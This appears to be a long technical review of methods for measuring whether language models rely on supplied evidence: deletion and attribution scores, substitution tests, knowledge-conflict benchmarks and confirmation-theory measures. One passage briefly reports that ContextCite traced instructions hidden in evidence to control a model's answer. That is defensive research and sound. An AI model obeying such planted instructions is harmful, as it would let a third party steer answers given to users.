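The simplest way to score every sentence is to delete them one at a time. The *leave-one-out* score of sentence sᵢ is:

LOO(sᵢ) = log P(a|q,e) − log P(a|q,e without sᵢ)

This score is the PMI of the answer and that sentence, given the rest of the evidence. For the three library sentences, the scores are 2.94, 3.46 and 0.02 nats. They measure only necessity and can miss a fact that appears in two sentences, because deleting either one leaves the other in place.

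Leave-one-out is also expensive, because scoring 98 sentences takes 99 runs of the model. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several ways to reduce the cost:

- They stored the calculations for the text before each deleted sentence, which the deletion doesn't change. This made the procedure about 1.6 times faster.
- They deleted whole paragraphs first, then tested single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
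- They scored the large model's answer with a smaller model from the same family. The scores from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model.

Together these methods could make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, but the smaller model may not have learned the same facts as the model that wrote the answer. Liu and colleagues found that their shortcuts reduced agreement with human annotators, who had marked the supporting sentences, less than they reduced agreement with the large model's own scores. The shortcuts therefore seem to preserve information about which sentences support the answer better than information about which sentences the large model's answer depended on.

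### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sentences at once and work out the effect of each one statistically. Their method extends LIME from classifiers to generated text:

1. Choose a random subset of the sentences, giving each one an even chance of staying in.
2. Give the model the question and that subset, and record the probability f of the original answer.
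3. Convert f to log-odds, log[f/(1 − f)]. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so they suit a model that adds up effects.
4. Repeat these steps, typically 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds as b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was deleted. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets small ones to exactly zero.
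6. Use the weights as the sentences' attribution scores.

With three sentences there are only eight subsets, so we can use each one once. The log-odds of 1931 average −0.36 in the four subsets that include sentence 1 and −3.42 in the four that don't. The weight of sentence 1 before the penalty is the difference, 3.06. The same calculation gives 3.59 for sentence 2 and 0.09 for sentence 3. Because the subsets are balanced, LASSO moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.1, the final scores are 2.96, 3.49 and 0.

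The scores identify the right two sentences, but the linear model can't represent that each sentence depends on the other. It predicts a probability of 0.17 for sentence 2 alone (the true value is 0.05) and 0.79 for all three sentences (the true value is 0.95). Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest testing the linear model's predictions on deletions it was not fitted to.

Random deletion needs relatively few runs because most answers draw on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the answer. ContextCite with 32 runs did at least as well as the methods it was compared with, including leave-one-out, across two question-answering datasets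 and one of news summaries.

Because ContextCite measures influence rather than support, it can find a sentence that the model misread and that a check for support might miss. It can also find text that someone planted to control the answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid such instructions in the evidence, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Planted instructions are easier to trace than ordinary facts, since a successful attack has a large effect by design.

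ContextCite can miss evidence that affects a statement through an earlier one. Suppose a document gives a man's year of birth, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite scores the second sentence with the first in place, so deleting the year from the document may not affect the age. As with PMI, a fact the model learned in training can also get a low score.

### Removal as a training reward

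In *SelfCite* (2025), Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used necessity and sufficiency to improve a model's citations. For a statement r, the full evidence C and the cited sentences E, they calculate:

probability drop = log P(r|C) − log P(r|C without E)

probability hold = log P(r|E) − log P(r|C)

The reward is the sum of the drop and the hold, which simplifies to log P(r|E) − log P(r|C without E). In the library example, citing sentences 1 and 2 gives a reward of 3.84 nats. Citing sentence 2 alone gives only 0.51, because the drop is 3.46 but the hold is −2.94.

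For each statement, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote ten candidate citations, and the procedure kept the one with the highest reward. The average F1 for citation quality rose from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer these citations, then choosing among ten candidates again, raised it to 79.1. Longer citations tend to get higher rewards, so Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations to make the lengths comparable. Without this step, the trained model's citations grew from an average of 106 tokens to 153 across all the test datasets, and F1 on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

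The reward measures the citations' effect on the model, but the F1 scores came from GPT-4o's judgements of whether the cited text supported the statement, so they don't show how many citations were faithful. The procedure also keeps the best candidate no matter how low its reward is, so an answer from memory can still receive a citation.

### Watching the answer itself

Experimenters who can't read a model's probabilities can still remove evidence and ask again. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this with three recent models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, on questions that are supposed to require several facts. For questions a model answered correctly, they deleted the evidence for one reasoning step and recorded how often the model then failed. They call this failure rate the *Behavioral Necessity Rate*.

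On three standard datasets, the average rate was only 17% to 27%. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 81.2% with all the evidence, 69.7% with one step missing, and 81.5% after deleting a similar amount of background text, so deletion alone did not lower accuracy. The average rate may be low because a model remembers the answer, finds a shorter route to it, or uses other evidence that the annotators didn't mark.

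Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 of the questions with invented names and added false chains of evidence leading to other answers. The average rate rose from 27% to 94%. This suggests the models had been using memory or shortcuts on the original questions, but the rebuilding changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the rise was due to each change.

A single deletion may leave other useful evidence in place, so Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) deleted evidence repeatedly in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. A model read a claim and a document, decided whether the document supported the claim, refuted it or did not give enough information, and cited the sentences it relied on. They deleted the cited sentences, asked again, and repeated this for four rounds. Once the evidence is gone, the model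 should answer "not enough information".

If a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and aᵣ is the accuracy after round r, measured against the original verdicts, their three scores are:

- *Immediate sensitivity* = 1 − a₁/a₀, the proportion of the accuracy lost after the first deletion.
- *End-state retention* = 1 − a₄/a₀, the proportion lost after the last one. Despite its name, a high value means that the verdicts did *not* persist.
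- *Ideal offset* = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4, which falls when a model keeps giving the original verdict in any round.

A model that always abandoned its verdict after the first deletion would score 100% on all three. The results on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, were as follows, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy before deletion | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
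|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with deletions | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

These scores mean that the ordinary Llama model's accuracy fell from 83% to about 47% after one round of deletion and about 27% after four. Deng and colleagues take the persistent verdicts as a sign of memory. But on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the same model's immediate sensitivity was 48% and its end-state retention was 93%. Most of the verdicts that survived the first deletion were gone by the fourth, which would be surprising if they came from memory. The model may have been relying on sentences it hadn't cited, or it may have answered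 "not enough information" because so little text was left.

Standard fine-tuning produced the most accurate model in the table and the one least affected by deletion. All its training examples included the evidence and had a verdict of supported or refuted, so it was never trained to answer "not enough information". This could explain why it kept giving verdicts, but not why about 86% of them were still correct after four rounds of deletion. Memory, uncited evidence or clues in the claims' wording could all have contributed.

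Deng and colleagues' training method, REAL, pairs each example with a copy that lacks the evidence and has "not enough information" as its answer. The near-perfect scores show that the model learned to give this answer when the evidence is missing, and it also did so on three datasets it hadn't trained on. When the evidence was present, REAL was sometimes less accurate than standard fine-tuning. On claims about the climate, its accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% for standard fine-tuning.

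### Removing the part of an image the model cited

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TerraAgent*, applied a similar test to questions about satellite and aerial photographs. Their system records which region of the image each part of its answer relies on. They covered that region and asked again, then replaced it with an object of the same kind from somewhere else. The *visual-dependency score* (VDS) covers the first change:

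VDS = 1 − (how often the answer survives masking)/(accuracy on the original images)

The *evidence-swap sensitivity* (ESS) uses the same formula for the replacement. VDS was 0.11 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.20 for LHRS-Bot, 0.28 for GeoChat and 0.49 for TerraAgent. ESS was between 0.02 and 0.04 for the three existing models and 0.34 for TerraAgent.

Huang and colleagues argue that masking the cited region is a stricter test than blacking out the whole image, because a model that relied on that region should then answer wrongly. Masking does test the citation more directly. But if the model still answers correctly, it may have found the answer elsewhere in the image, which a black image rules out. The replacement has a similar problem, because exchanging one building for another doesn't change the right answer when the question is whether the photograph contains a building.

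TerraAgent's lead also comes partly from how the comparison was set up. The system calculates VDS while answering, and asks again or withdraws the answer if the score is too low. The masking test also deletes TerraAgent's written note about the region, while the other models have no such notes.

### What else a deletion changes

Deleting evidence can affect the answer for reasons other than the loss of information. Text with parts removed may be unlike anything the model saw in training, and *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) warns that this alone can change the model's behaviour. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, add that the result can then reflect the model's prior and its random starting weights. One remedy, described in *Goodhart's Law Applies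 to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), is to retrain the model on text with the same kind of deletions, but the experimenter is then testing a different model.

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the remaining text, even if the result is grammatical. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John, so the deletion adds a false statement as well as removing a true one. When *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) removes all the evidence for an answer, it also repairs connecting words that no longer connect to anything, but leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

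Deleting evidence also shortens the prompt, so the usual control is to delete the same amount of irrelevant text. This control can change the conclusion. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) tested models that predict whether a conference will accept a scientific paper. One model's predictions moved by an average of 0.125 standard deviations when the evidence was removed. But across 93 papers, removing evidence lowered its predictions by only 0.031 more than removing neutral text, and the margin of error included zero, so the movement may not have been a response to the evidence.

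Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, deleted a supporting sentence and, separately, a non-supporting sentence of the same token length from the same paragraph. In their preliminary data, 63% to 78% of answers stayed the same after both deletions. In the main test, when the answer stayed the same after both, deleting the supporting sentence lowered its probability more only 53.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Leave-one-out would therefore be almost useless for these answers, although selecting unchanged answers leaves the hardest cases. In another test, which used automatically shortened texts and also counted answers that changed, the corresponding figure was 75%.

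Lei and Liu did much better by comparing the model's scores for every possible first token, including those it would almost never choose. Their measure is 1 minus the correlation between the scores before and after a deletion. In 82.7% of the cases where neither deletion changed the answer, the measure was higher for deleting the supporting sentence than for the other deletion. The supporting sentence had therefore affected the model, even though its answer stayed the same.

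A model told to answer only from the documents may refuse once the passage containing the answer is removed. Even the model in case C, which ignores the passage, would then appear to depend on it. Deleting irrelevant text doesn't control for these refusals, because the documents still contain the answer.

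## What does changing what the evidence says show?

An experimenter can reduce the problem of refusals by editing the evidence instead of deleting it. Deletion leaves the model to refuse or answer from memory. A *substitution test* changes a fact in the passage so that the passage supports a different answer from the one in the model's memory. Unlike deletion, this edit distinguishes the model in case B, which follows the text about the Moon landing, from the model in case C, which ignores it.

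The matching score takes PMI and replaces the evidence-free probability with the edited-evidence probability:

log P(a|q,e) − log P(a|q,e')

This score is 4.55 nats in case A, 2.98 in case B and 0.14 in case C, whereas PMI was 0.085 in both B and C. A model's knowledge of the answer doesn't cap the score, because the edited passage can push the probability of the original answer towards zero. The philosophical measure S similarly compares the probability of a hypothesis if the evidence is true with its probability if the evidence is false.

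### Running the test

A careful version has five steps:

1. Ask the question without documents, and keep it only if the model gives the same answer as the passage.
2. Ask again with the original passage, and check that the model still gives that answer.
3. Choose a different answer of the same type, such as another year, and put it wherever the original appears. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses the same substitute in every document, so that a model can't recover the original by comparing them.
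4. Check that the edited passage reads naturally, supports the new answer and contains no other clue to the old one.
5. Ask the question with the edited passage in a new conversation, and classify the response.

The experimenter supplies the passage, so the result doesn't depend on whether a retriever found good evidence, an advantage that *FIDES* (2026) emphasises. If the edited passage dates the Moon landing to 1974, the response could take several forms:

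| Response | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| "1974" | The model followed the edit. |
| "1969" | The model didn't use the passage, or it read the passage and rejected the date. |
| "I can't tell." | The edit affected the response, but the model adopted neither date. |
| "The passage gives 1974, but the landing was in 1969." | The model read the passage and also used its memory. |
| "1972" | The edit disrupted the answer without replacing it. |

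A program that only searches for "1974" would wrongly count the response that reports the conflict as following the edit. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore count a model as misled only if its response contains the false answer and not the true one. People who checked 450 of these automatic classifications disagreed with 26, mostly because of alternative names, formatting or hedged answers.

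### From swapped names to fluent falsehoods

The method goes back to Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their software found the answer in a passage and replaced it with a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany, and the model still answered "Germany". Their main measure, the *memorization ratio*, covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage:

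M = pₒ/(pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is how often the model keeps the original answer and pₛ is how often it gives the substitute. For a T5 model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. The ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion on familiar answers.

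The ratio leaves out responses that match neither answer, and these were common. For example, after an edit changed the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" in the passage to "Chile", the model translated the name as "the oiled bird". Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such responses, and 19 gave an answer that wasn't in the passage.

Much of this tendency to repeat memorized answers came from how the models were trained. Adding edited passages to the training data cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions for a model trained with several passages per question.

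Human graders also found only 84% of the same-type swaps grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages, and a swap can leave the rest of a passage describing the original person or place. Later experimenters have often written false passages from scratch. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that models followed fluent false passages about 96% of the time in work by Xie and colleagues (2024), and attributes the difference from Longpre and colleagues' results to the coherence of the text. But the two studies also used different models, and *Three Regimes* did not vary coherence in its own experiments.

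Those experiments put one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had given their own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Not every question created a conflict, because GPT-5.5 could correctly answer only 62% of them on its own and Claude 52%. Still, when they had not answered first, both models gave the false answer 98.7% of the time on questions about the most popular third of the subjects.

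Zhou and colleagues tested 15 systems, asking each model only questions it had answered correctly without documents. They edited one statement in the documents to support a particular wrong answer. A strict prompt instructed the model to trust the documents even if they seemed mistaken, and a permissive prompt allowed it to overrule them. On trivia questions, GPT-5.6 gave that wrong answer 20% of the time with the strict prompt and 8% with the permissive one. For Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine, the rates were 50% and 41%. Across three datasets, the average rate was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points higher with the strict prompt. Reviewers approved 88% of a sample of 1,000 edits, and excluding the faulty ones hardly changed the effect of the prompt.

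GPT-5.6's 20% is far below the rate at which GPT-5.5 accepted a single false sentence. A model may be more likely to overlook or doubt one edited statement in a longer text, but the questions and instructions also differed. A follow rate therefore depends on the instructions and the style of the edit as well as the model.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) includes a test in which the evidence doesn't contradict anything the system remembers. The test uses two copies of a passage that differ only in the invented value given for one fact. A system can answer correctly for both copies only by using their content. This is like case A, the unknown library. The paper tests contradictions of well-known facts separately.

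### The same question with different evidence

Other recent tests compare more than two versions of the evidence. Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, took 40 questions about Wikipedia passages and gave each one four sets of documents. For a question about the year of the Sichuan earthquake, the sets were:

- a document giving 2008, from which the model should answer and cite its source;
- the same document among irrelevant ones, which should not change the response;
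- only irrelevant documents, for which the model should decline to answer;
- the original document and a false one giving 2010, for which the model should report a conflict.

*Quartet consistency* is the proportion of questions for which a model responds correctly to all four sets. Deswal tested each model with a plain prompt and with a prompt that first asked it to classify the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. The results, in percent, were:

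| Model and prompt | Correct answers when supported | Declined without support | Reported the conflict | Quartet consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain | 73.8 | 100 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, classify first | 73.8 | 20.0 | 90.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 70.0 | 100 | 70.0 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, classify first | 85.0 | 90.0 | 22.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, plain | 91.2 | 100 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
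| Gemini 3.5 Flash, classify first | 91.2 | 100 | 95.0 | 87.5 |

Prompting Qwen to classify first did not change its answer accuracy, but cut its quartet consistency from 50% to 15%. Qwen often reported a conflict after the supporting document was removed, even though no competing answer remained. The same prompt raised Llama's answer accuracy by 15 points, but its consistency fell because it answered most questions that had contradictory documents.

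These percentages come from 40 questions, so each question changes quartet consistency by 2.5 percentage points. The conflicting set also contains both the true document and the false one. A model that answers "2008" may have taken the year from the true document or from memory, so this part of the test shows whether the model reports the disagreement, but not which source it used.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built a larger test called PFaithBench, with four sets of 762 to 1,000 questions. Each question comes with a passage that contains the answer and a nearly identical passage that doesn't. They made the second, insufficient passage by replacing a key fact with an irrelevant one, removing it or blurring it. They told 39 models to answer only from the passage, and to reply "I don't know" if they couldn't. *Strict faithfulness accuracy* is the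 proportion of questions that a model both answers correctly with the sufficient passage and declines to answer with the insufficient one. Thirty-five of the models answered without enough evidence more often than they declined despite having enough.

Qwen3.6-27B shows how misleading answer accuracy can be. The model can answer directly or write out its reasoning first:

| Mode | Correct with sufficient evidence | Declined with insufficient evidence | Both |
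|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 78.5% | 72.2% | 55.2% |
| Reasoning first | 81.4% | 43.4% | 33.8% |

Reasoning before answering looks better if we count only correct answers, but a model could get a perfect score on that measure in three of the four sets by answering every question from memory, because their passages are true. A separate score for declining shows most of the problem here, but not whether the model responded correctly to both versions of the same question. With scores of 81.4% and 43.4%, the proportion of questions with both responses correct could be from about 25% to 43%.

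Two of the four sets also serve as a substitution test because they pair the same 791 questions with true passages and with passages that contain a false fact. With reasoning, Qwen3.6-27B gave the passage's answer 89.6% of the time for true passages and 54.2% for false ones. It declined to answer for only 4% of the false passages, so about 42% of its responses to them contradicted the passage. Zhang and colleagues put all wrong answers in one class, so their results don't show whether the model answered from memory or misread the passage.

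### A document that contradicts the picture

The supplied text can also conflict with a photograph instead of the model's memory. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) asked 2,000 questions about photographs, such as what colour a bus was, and supplied a short description with each one. The false description differed from the true one only in naming a similar wrong answer, such as another colour. With the true description, four open models answered between 92.5% and 94.2% of the questions correctly. With the false one, they switched to the false answer on between 34.8% and 71.4% of the questions they had answered correctly. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested on a subset of 500 questions, switched on 34.1% of those it had answered correctly.

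Preferring the text is sometimes reasonable, for example when the photograph is badly blurred. Basavaraj and Chandel therefore compared the models with an *ideal observer*, a theoretical reasoner that combines evidence by Bayes' rule. If a is the answer in the picture and b is the claim in the text, the log-odds of the text's claim are log[P(b)/P(a)]. They measured these in four conditions:

- with a blank image and no text, as a baseline;
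- with the picture alone;
- with a blank image and the false text;
- with the picture and the false text together.

Subtracting the baseline from the other three measurements gives x_I for the picture, x_T for the text and y for the combination. If the two sources are independent given the true answer, Bayes' rule simply adds their log-odds, so y should equal x_I + x_T. They then estimated the weights each model actually used:

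y = w_I x_I + w_T x_T

An ideal observer has both weights equal to 1. Suppose the baseline is zero, the picture contributes −3 and the text contributes 2.5. The ideal total is −0.5, which gives the text's claim a probability of 0.38. The weights found for LLaVA-1.6 are 0.63 for the picture and 0.78 for the text. Its total is therefore 0.06 and the probability is 0.51, so the model narrowly chooses the false claim. InternVL3, with weights of 0.90 and 0.61, gives that claim a probability of only 0.24.

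The comparison with the ideal observer is limited because simple addition accounted for only 35% to 56% of the variation in the models' combined responses. It also treats each model's own reaction to the text as the correct measure of the text's strength, so a model that gave every description far too much weight could still pass if it added the two sources correctly.

A model may also give the false answer because it already tends to favour that answer. To check for this, Basavaraj and Chandel matched questions in pairs. If the bus is red in one question's picture and blue in its text, the other question swaps the colours. A model that answers "blue" to both is following neither source consistently. The table gives the results for 816 pairs, along with the estimated weights and the proportion of correct answers abandoned.

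| Model | Correct answers abandoned | Picture weight | Text weight | Followed text twice | Followed picture twice | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 34.8% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL | 47.9% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 62.3% | 0.63 | 0.78 | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 71.4% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 56% | 16% | 28% |

When a model gives the same answer to both questions in a pair, that answer matches the text for exactly one of them. A test that used only one question from each pair would therefore find LLaVA-1.6 following the text about 61% of the time, although it followed the text on both questions in only 41% of pairs.

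### Dependence through the model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. If an experimenter swaps the image, the model may answer directly from the new image, or it may write new reasoning and answer from that. The experimenter can separate these routes by swapping the image but keeping the reasoning the model wrote about the original.

Suppose the original photograph shows a red bus and the new one a blue bus. These invented numbers give the probability that the model answers "red":

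| Image | Written reasoning | Probability of "red" |
|---|---|---|
| red bus | about the red bus | 0.97 |
| blue bus | about the blue bus | 0.04 |
| blue bus | kept from the red bus | 0.90 |

When the model writes new reasoning, the swap lowers the probability by 0.93. When the reasoning stays fixed, the swap lowers it by only 0.07, which is the direct effect of the image. The remaining 0.86 comes from the change in the reasoning. The answer depends strongly on the image, but if the model misdescribed the bus in its reasoning, it would probably repeat the mistake in its answer, even with the image available.

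A small direct effect doesn't show that the model ignored the image. When the image is changed but the model's earlier reasoning is kept, the two contradict each other, so the model has to rely on one over the other. If the reasoning already states the answer, the model can copy it. Similarly, an experimenter who edits a passage in a document but keeps the model's earlier notes measures only the passage's direct effect.

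### What resistance to a false text means

If a model repeats a false claim from the passage that it wouldn't otherwise have given, the passage affected its answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the passage or judged it to be wrong.

A model is sometimes right to reject an edit. Longpre and colleagues also swapped answers for ones of a different type, so that one passage had the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. On questions similar to the training data, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time when a name replaced a date or number. They point out that a model may have good reason to doubt such a passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found impossible claims among the false sentences that Llama 4 Maverick rejected, including one that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the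 father of the American politician Rand Paul.

Changing the instructions can help distinguish a model that rejects a text from one that can't use it. In that paper's test of 100 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 7.6% of the time when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge, and every time when the prompt told it to use only the document. Llama 4 Maverick's rates were 50.6% and 100%. So the lower rates under the first instruction don't mean the models couldn't use the document. An experimenter can also ask the model which answer the passage gives. If the model reports that answer correctly but still gives its own, it has read the passage without adopting its claim.

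Resisting the text is not always desirable either. Basavaraj and Chandel tested a rule that replaced a model's answer with its answer from the picture alone whenever the two differed. The rule raised accuracy by 19 to 44 points when the text was false, but lowered it by 47 to 53 points when the text was true and the picture was heavily blurred.

### When the text and memory agree

A substitution test shows what a model does when the passage conflicts with its memory, but users often want to know where an answer came from when the two agree. The conflict itself may change how the model produces its answer. A model could answer "1969" from memory when the passage also gives 1969, but rely on the passage when it has been edited to give an unexpected date.

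In three of the four models Basavaraj and Chandel tested, the share of attention on the picture rose when the text was false, mainly in the last third of the layers. Attention doesn't prove that a model used the picture, but the rise is some indirect evidence that models process conflicting sources differently from agreeing ones. Basavaraj and Chandel nevertheless conclude that the abandoned answers were never grounded in the picture. That doesn't follow, because a model could have used the picture when both sources agreed and switched to the text when they didn't.

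In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) changed texts to make models' memory unhelpful rather than to contradict it. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten versions of each text with invented names, dates and numbers. The questions still required the same reasoning. For reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, the accuracy of nine models fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, even though the invented texts contained all the information needed. Familiarity apparently helped the models with the original texts, although unfamiliar names may also be harder to track.

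When the models failed on these invented versions, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. A test that looks only for the remembered answer would therefore miss most of the effect of familiarity. Tighidet and colleagues also tested versions in which they replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell until about half of them were invented, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. The models had more trouble with a text that partly contradicted their memory than with one about people and places they had never encountered.

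## How does confirmation theory measure the support evidence gives?

PMI is the logarithm of a ratio between two probabilities, but other formulas can compare the same two numbers. Philosophers have argued at length about which formula is best in *confirmation theory*, the study of how evidence makes a hypothesis more or less credible, and several of their objections apply directly to PMI. In the formulas below, P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before we take the evidence e into account, and P(h|e) is its probability given e.

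### Firmness and relevance

The claim that evidence confirms a hypothesis can mean that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called *firmness*. It can also mean that the evidence has made the hypothesis more probable than it was, which is *relevance*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates the difference with a positive test for a rare disease.

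Suppose the disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test is positive for 90% of people who have it and 5% of people who don't. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive, but so do 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive has a 90 in 5,085 chance of having the disease, or about 1.8%. The result has made the disease about 18 times as probable, so it confirms that the person has the disease in the sense of relevance. In the sense of firmness, it confirms that the person is healthy, because that is still 98.2% probable.

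Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, call firmness absolute confirmation and relevance incremental confirmation, and think that everyday use of the word mixes the two. Confirmation theorists now mostly study relevance. One reason is an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Robyn Dawes. A child says their father abused them, and a psychiatrist declares that this confirms the father's guilt. If the child doesn't report any abuse, the psychiatrist declares that this confirms it too, because violence may have frightened the child into denying it. Firmness allows both verdicts, since the probability of guilt could be high either way. Relevance allows at most one of them, because P(h) is a weighted average of P(h|e) and P(h|¬e), where ¬e means that e is false, so if one of them is above P(h), the other must be below it.

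The evidence-given probability measures firmness, so a test that used it alone would have the same flaw. In case C, the model that ignores the passage gives the answer 1969 a probability of 0.98 with the original passage and 0.85 with the edited one. Such a test would count both passages as confirming 1969, although the edited one contradicts it. Likelihood contrasts measure relevance. The evidence-free probability is 0.90, so by this measure the original passage slightly confirms 1969 and the edited one slightly disconfirms it.

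### Four measures of relevance

Four measures are at the centre of the debate:

D = P(h|e) − P(h)

R = log [P(h|e) / P(h)]

L = log [P(e|h) / P(e|¬h)]

Z = [P(h|e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)] if the evidence raises the probability of h, and [P(h|e) − P(h)] / P(h) if it lowers it

D is the change in the hypothesis's probability, and R is the logarithm of the factor by which it changed. L compares how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true with how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. The statistician I. J. Good called this the *weight of evidence*. Z is the share of the doubt about the hypothesis that the evidence removes or, when the evidence counts against the hypothesis, the share of its probability that the hypothesis loses.

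L seems to need different information from the other three, but Bayes' theorem connects them. The *odds* of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the theorem can be written as:

P(h|e)/P(¬h|e) = [P(h)/P(¬h)] × [P(e|h)/P(e|¬h)]

Taking logarithms shows that L is the new log-odds minus the old log-odds, so an experimenter can calculate all four measures from P(h) and P(h|e). For the positive test, D is 0.017, R is 2.87, L is 2.89 and Z is 0.017.

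The measures always agree on whether evidence confirms a hypothesis, but they disagree about how much. *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, 2007) gives four changes in probability that eight existing measures rank in eight different orders. The table shows D, R and L for those changes, along with Z, a measure proposed in the same paper.

| Probability before | Probability after | D | R | L | Z |
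|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.77 | 3.14 | 0.31 |
| 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.16 | 1.65 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 3.04 | 0.93 |

R and Z rank the four changes in opposite orders. R is highest when an improbable hypothesis becomes several times more probable, and Z is highest when little doubt remains.

### What each measure assumes

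A theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where D, R and L part ways. It starts from two principles that they share. The score must depend only on the probabilities of h, e and their combinations, and for any one hypothesis, evidence that leaves it more probable must confirm it more. Adding one further axiom then picks out D, R or L, along with any measure that always gives the same ranking:

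- **Disjunction of alternatives (D).** Take two hypotheses that can't both be true. Evidence confirms "h₁ or h₂" more than it confirms h₁ alone exactly when it makes h₂ more probable.
- **Law of likelihood (R).** Evidence confirms h₁ more than h₂ exactly when the evidence is more probable if h₁ is true than if h₂ is true.
- **Modularity (L).** Suppose two pieces of evidence are independent of each other if h is true, and also if h is false. Then the first piece confirms h to the same degree whether or not we already have the second.

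No measure that satisfies the shared principles can satisfy any two of these axioms, though each sounds reasonable. For example, the first two conflict when someone draws a card from a pack and tells us that it is black. The hypotheses "it is the seven of spades" and "it is a spade" both guarantee a black card, so the law of likelihood requires the evidence to confirm them equally, and R is 0.69 for both. But "it is a spade" means "it is the seven of spades or some other spade", and learning that the card is black makes some other spade more probable. The disjunction axiom therefore requires the evidence to confirm "it is a spade" more. D meets this requirement, since it is 0.25 for "it is a spade" and 0.02 for "it is the seven of spades".

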